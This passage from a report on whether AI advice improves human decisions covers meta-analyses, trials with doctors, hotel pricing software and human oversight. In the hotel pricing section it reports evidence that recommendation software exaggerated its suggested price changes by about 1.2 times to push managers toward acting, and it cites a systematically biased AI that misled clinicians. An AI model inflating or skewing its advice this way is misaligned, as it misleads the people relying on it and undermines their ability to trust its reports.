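None of these experiments compared advice to raise a number with advice to lower it. Berger and colleagues came closest, by separating cases where the right answer was "yes" from those where it was "no". Their rule did better than ordinary advice on the "yes" cases in all ten datasets, but on the "no" cases in only five. This may mean that people with advice are especially prone to miss a cancer or a deepfake, but it doesn't show that they resist advice to say "yes" more than advice to say "no". The statistical correction of demand planners' forecasts treated increases and decreases separately, but it corrected the changes planners had made rather than their response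 to advice.

A rental website could give recommended price cuts and increases equal weight by following a fixed rule, such as always setting the price halfway between the owner's figure and its own. Researchers would still need to test whether owners accept the result. An owner who dislikes charging less could start with a higher figure, or cancel the new price only when it is lower.

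## Does AI advice improve human decisions overall?

Whether AI advice improves people's decisions depends on what those decisions are compared with. A flat owner may set better prices with a website's advice than without it, but still earn less than if the website had set the prices itself.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a person who uses AI with the person alone, with the AI alone, or with whichever of the two does better. The table shows the share of right decisions on two invented tasks:

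| | AI is better at the task | Person is better at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65% | 80% |
| AI alone | 80% | 65% |
| Person with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Change from person alone | +10 points | −3 points |
| Change from AI alone | −5 points | +12 points |
| Change from the better of the two | −5 points | −3 points |

On the first task, a company that only compared its staff's accuracy with and without the AI would report a success, although the AI alone would have made more right decisions. On the second, the software's developer could truthfully advertise that people using the software are 12 points more accurate than the software alone, but the staff were even more accurate before they had it.

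Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement on both the person alone and the AI alone "human-AI synergy". Synergy is harder to achieve, but it isn't always the relevant test. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the realistic alternative to a doctor with AI is a doctor without it, so augmentation is the relevant test. Synergy matters to a company that is free to use the AI alone, because without it the company is paying people who don't improve its decisions.

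### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro's team pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026 they released a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. The two analyses share almost no studies.

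Both report Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the combination usually does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The 2026 estimate of synergy is less certain than the size of the analysis suggests, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Without the outliers, the estimate shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero.

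In the 2024 analysis, when people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (+0.19), though that gain could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI both do the whole task and the person then picks an answer.

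In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence had a significant effect. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations had larger gains over people working alone. This isn't strong evidence that explanations have improved, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments with each other, tested many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and call the result exploratory. Explanations can also raise accuracy just by making people trust a good AI more.

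Who was better at the task mattered most in 2024. The combination beat both members when the person was better (+0.46) and fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The last row is a calculation that assumes the person's and the AI's errors are independent:

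| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying pictures of birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| At least one of them is right | 88% | 95% |

People came close to the best possible result with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People's tendency to stick to their own answers may also contribute, since it does less harm when those answers are usually better than the AI's.

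### Trials with doctors

Several randomized trials have tested whether doctors diagnose written cases better with a language model. In the best-known one, described in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 plus their usual reference sources or those sources alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, and showed 53 of them suggestions from GPT-5.

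| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The gain in Goh's trial could easily be due to chance, but the gains in the other two trials were clear. In all three, the AI alone did better than doctors using it.

Bentegeac and colleagues found that when a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. They also report that just one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seems to include every answer that was right at first, even those where GPT-5 agreed, so the figure doesn't show how well doctors resist wrong advice.

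Doctors in the AI group were right in 25% of cases before they saw the suggestions, compared with 37% in the group without AI. The doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard on their first answer because they knew that help was coming. Their accuracy rose by 32 percentage points after they saw the suggestions, but ended 20 points above that of the group without AI. Studies that test the same doctors before and after advice can therefore exaggerate its benefit.

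*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used such a before-and-after design. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with citations to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The citations seem to have made both good and bad advice more convincing:

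| | Physician thought a citation supported the AI | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer after being wrong | 77% | 34% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 35% | 92% |

The second row covers only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the citations more generously.

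AI can also help with decisions about treatment. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a second trial by Goh and colleagues found that 92 physicians scored 6.5 percentage points higher on managing patient care when they used GPT-4, but took about two minutes longer per case.

Across many studies, AI advice has a modest benefit for doctors. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 42 studies by Tretow and colleagues, which found an effect size (g) of 0.22 for diagnostic accuracy. An abstract reposted in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes a review of 52 clinical studies in which junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they answered first. We would expect this if doctors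 mostly use AI advice too little, because answering first gives them a position to defend.

### Do patients benefit?

Diagnosis is easier from a written case than in a clinic, because someone has already asked the right questions and left out most of the irrelevant details. Two studies in Africa tested AI advice with real patients.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. Experts more often judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when officers had the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI, compared with 2.0% of the other patients.

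After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that fewer treatments failed with the AI, but the difference could still be due to chance. Because so few treatments failed, even a trial with more than 9,000 patients could have missed a modest benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a serious warning and rated its advice as safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%.

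An earlier study at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI. Fewer errors should eventually improve patients' health, but most people with minor infections recover whatever the clinician does.

In Nigeria, the gains may not have been real improvements in care at all. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked health workers to write a care plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. (For ethical reasons, neither plan affected the patient's treatment.)

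The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also gave mixed results. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for anemia and urinary tract infections that would have come back negative.

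The AI's recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's plan as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Researchers who instead counted how often health workers changed their minds, or asked reviewers to grade the notes, would have concluded that the AI was a success.

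### When is it rational to ignore good advice?

The Kenyan officers may have been wrong to ignore so many warnings, but people sometimes have good reasons not to act on good advice, such as the time it takes.

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine hotels where software recommended room prices and managers set them. The software changed its recommendation for a room about once a week, but managers changed the price only about every five weeks. When they did, they chose exactly the recommended price about 85% of the time.

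Garcia and colleagues estimated how much hotels lose by not charging the best price. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' use of the recommendations reduced this expected loss by only 1–2%. Letting the software set prices would have reduced it by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. These figures come from a model fitted to the managers' behavior, not from an experiment in which the software set prices.

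The managers may have had good reason to leave small pricing errors uncorrected. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best price. Suppose that a price $5 too low costs the hotel $1 and a price $10 too low costs $4. If the time a manager spends changing a price is worth $2, the manager should leave the first price alone and correct the second. The hotels' records fit this pattern. On a given day, managers changed fewer than 1% of prices when the recommendation hadn't moved since their last change, and more than 11% when it had moved by over 10%. An experimenter would count the uncorrected $5 error as underreliance, even though correcting it would cost more than it earned.

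Another good reason to override the software is that its recommendations are exaggerated. The software can change a price without effort, so its designer would like prices to change more often than is worthwhile for a busy manager. Garcia and colleagues argue that this gives the designer a reason to overstate changes, and estimate that the recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as the software's information justified. If that information called for a $10 increase, the software recommended $12. A manager who knows this should change the price by less than the software recommends.

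When managers set a price by hand instead of copying the recommendation, they passed on only about 72% of the recommended change on average. In a laboratory this would look like anchoring on the old price. Garcia and colleagues attribute it partly to managers correcting for the software's exaggeration and partly to managers' own information, since managers are most likely to set a price by hand when they know something that contradicts the recommendation. But their model assumes that managers know how much the software exaggerates. If managers gave the advice too little weight, as people often do in experiments, this could appear in the model as a sensible correction.

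The hotels could gain from letting software set prices even if every manager behaved rationally. About 80% of the estimated benefit comes from changing prices more often, because software removes the effort that made it sensible for managers to wait. Some pricing companies offer a compromise in which the software changes prices within an agreed range and a person must approve any change outside it.

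People also have good reason to override an AI's recommendation when they have information the AI lacks, as the merchants at the chain of spare-parts shops did, or when it is optimized for a different goal from theirs.

### Small errors in the same direction

A bias that hardly matters in one decision can matter a lot to an organization that makes thousands. Suppose a company forecasts sales of 1,000 products, each of which should sell 100 units. If each forecast is typically off by 20 units in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about 630 units (20 × √1,000). If planners also add 5 units to every forecast, the total rises by 5,000. The bias is a quarter as large as the random error in each forecast, but it has about eight times the effect on the total.

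The same can happen when people resist one direction of advice. Suppose a company lets 1,000 flats, and its software correctly recommends a $20 cut for half of them and a $20 increase for the other half. The staff refuse 350 recommendations in total:

| | Equal resistance to cuts and increases | More resistance to cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts refused | 175 | 250 |
| Increases refused | 175 | 100 |
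| Average error over all flats | $0 | $3 too high |

Both companies have 350 badly priced flats. Charging too little for one flat doesn't make up for charging too much for another, so a company can lose money even when its average error is zero. The second company will also have more empty flats than it planned for. Similarly, a fund whose experts accept an AI's wrong rejections more readily than its wrong approvals will invest in too few projects. It may not notice, because it never learns how the rejected projects would have turned out.

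AI advice can also be skewed in one direction. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. If doctors moved a quarter of the way towards the models' recommendations, costs would rise by 55%. Some of the extra tests may be worth having, but a hospital can't expect lower costs for other patients to offset the extra spending.

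Explanations may not protect people from biased AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

### What happens as AI gets better?

If a person's ability to judge advice stays the same, a more accurate AI makes the person's decisions better but can turn their overrides from a benefit into a cost. Suppose that, in a yes-or-no task, someone overrides 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations and only 5% of its right ones:

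| AI alone | Errors the person corrects | Errors the person adds | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 points | 4 points | 84% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.5 points | 89.5% |
| 98% | 0.8 points | 4.9 points | 93.9% |

This person is good at telling right advice from wrong, but once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time, it makes so few errors that they would reject more right advice than wrong. To keep helping, they would have to override the AI less often and more selectively. That may be difficult if the remaining errors are in the hardest cases, but easy if they look absurd to a person.

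AI is already more accurate than doctors on many written cases. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that, using the records of 76 emergency patients, OpenAI's o1 made the right diagnosis 67% of the time and doctors 50–55%. o1, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are well behind the current models, so these studies probably understate how well AI can now do alone.

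One response is to stop asking people to review every recommendation. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, AI advice did not improve accuracy on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team worked on that experiment. The AI would handle cases where its confidence is high, and radiologists would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. Another option is to combine independent judgments by a fixed rule.

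The meta-analyses offer some support for dividing the work between people and AI. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work this way, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments with some division of labor had better results on both augmentation and synergy. This again compares different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may explain the result.

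### What people still add

When an AI outperforms doctors on a written case, some of the credit belongs to whoever examined the patient and recorded details such as a rash or a medication. Abaluck and colleagues found that the language model gave better feedback when it received symptoms recorded by the physician rather than by the health worker, although this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. People may therefore contribute more by collecting good information for the AI than by checking its conclusions.

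However accurate the AI is, someone also has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. People can make that judgment in advance instead of overriding individual recommendations. For example, a hospital can decide how many needless tests it will accept to catch one more case, and apply the same threshold to everyone. A doctor would still need to depart from the threshold for a patient with unusual wishes.

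Human advisers can also make people more willing to accept good advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank, where an AI produced advice about investing in personal loans and bankers could change it. The bankers changed the advice significantly without making it better or worse on average. Customers followed the bankers' version more closely than the AI's own advice, especially for risky investments, and earned more as a result.

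A follow-up experiment suggested that customers followed the bankers' advice because they found a human adviser more trustworthy, not because they expected better advice. That trust would also make customers more likely to follow bad advice.

Finally, a person can take responsibility for a decision, which the law sometimes requires. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require that people can oversee high-risk systems. An official who has to defend a decision to the person it affects needs enough time to examine the case and enough authority to reject the AI's recommendation. If the official has 30 seconds per case and approves every recommendation, the decisions will be as accurate as the AI's, and the official will take the blame for errors they had no real chance to catch.
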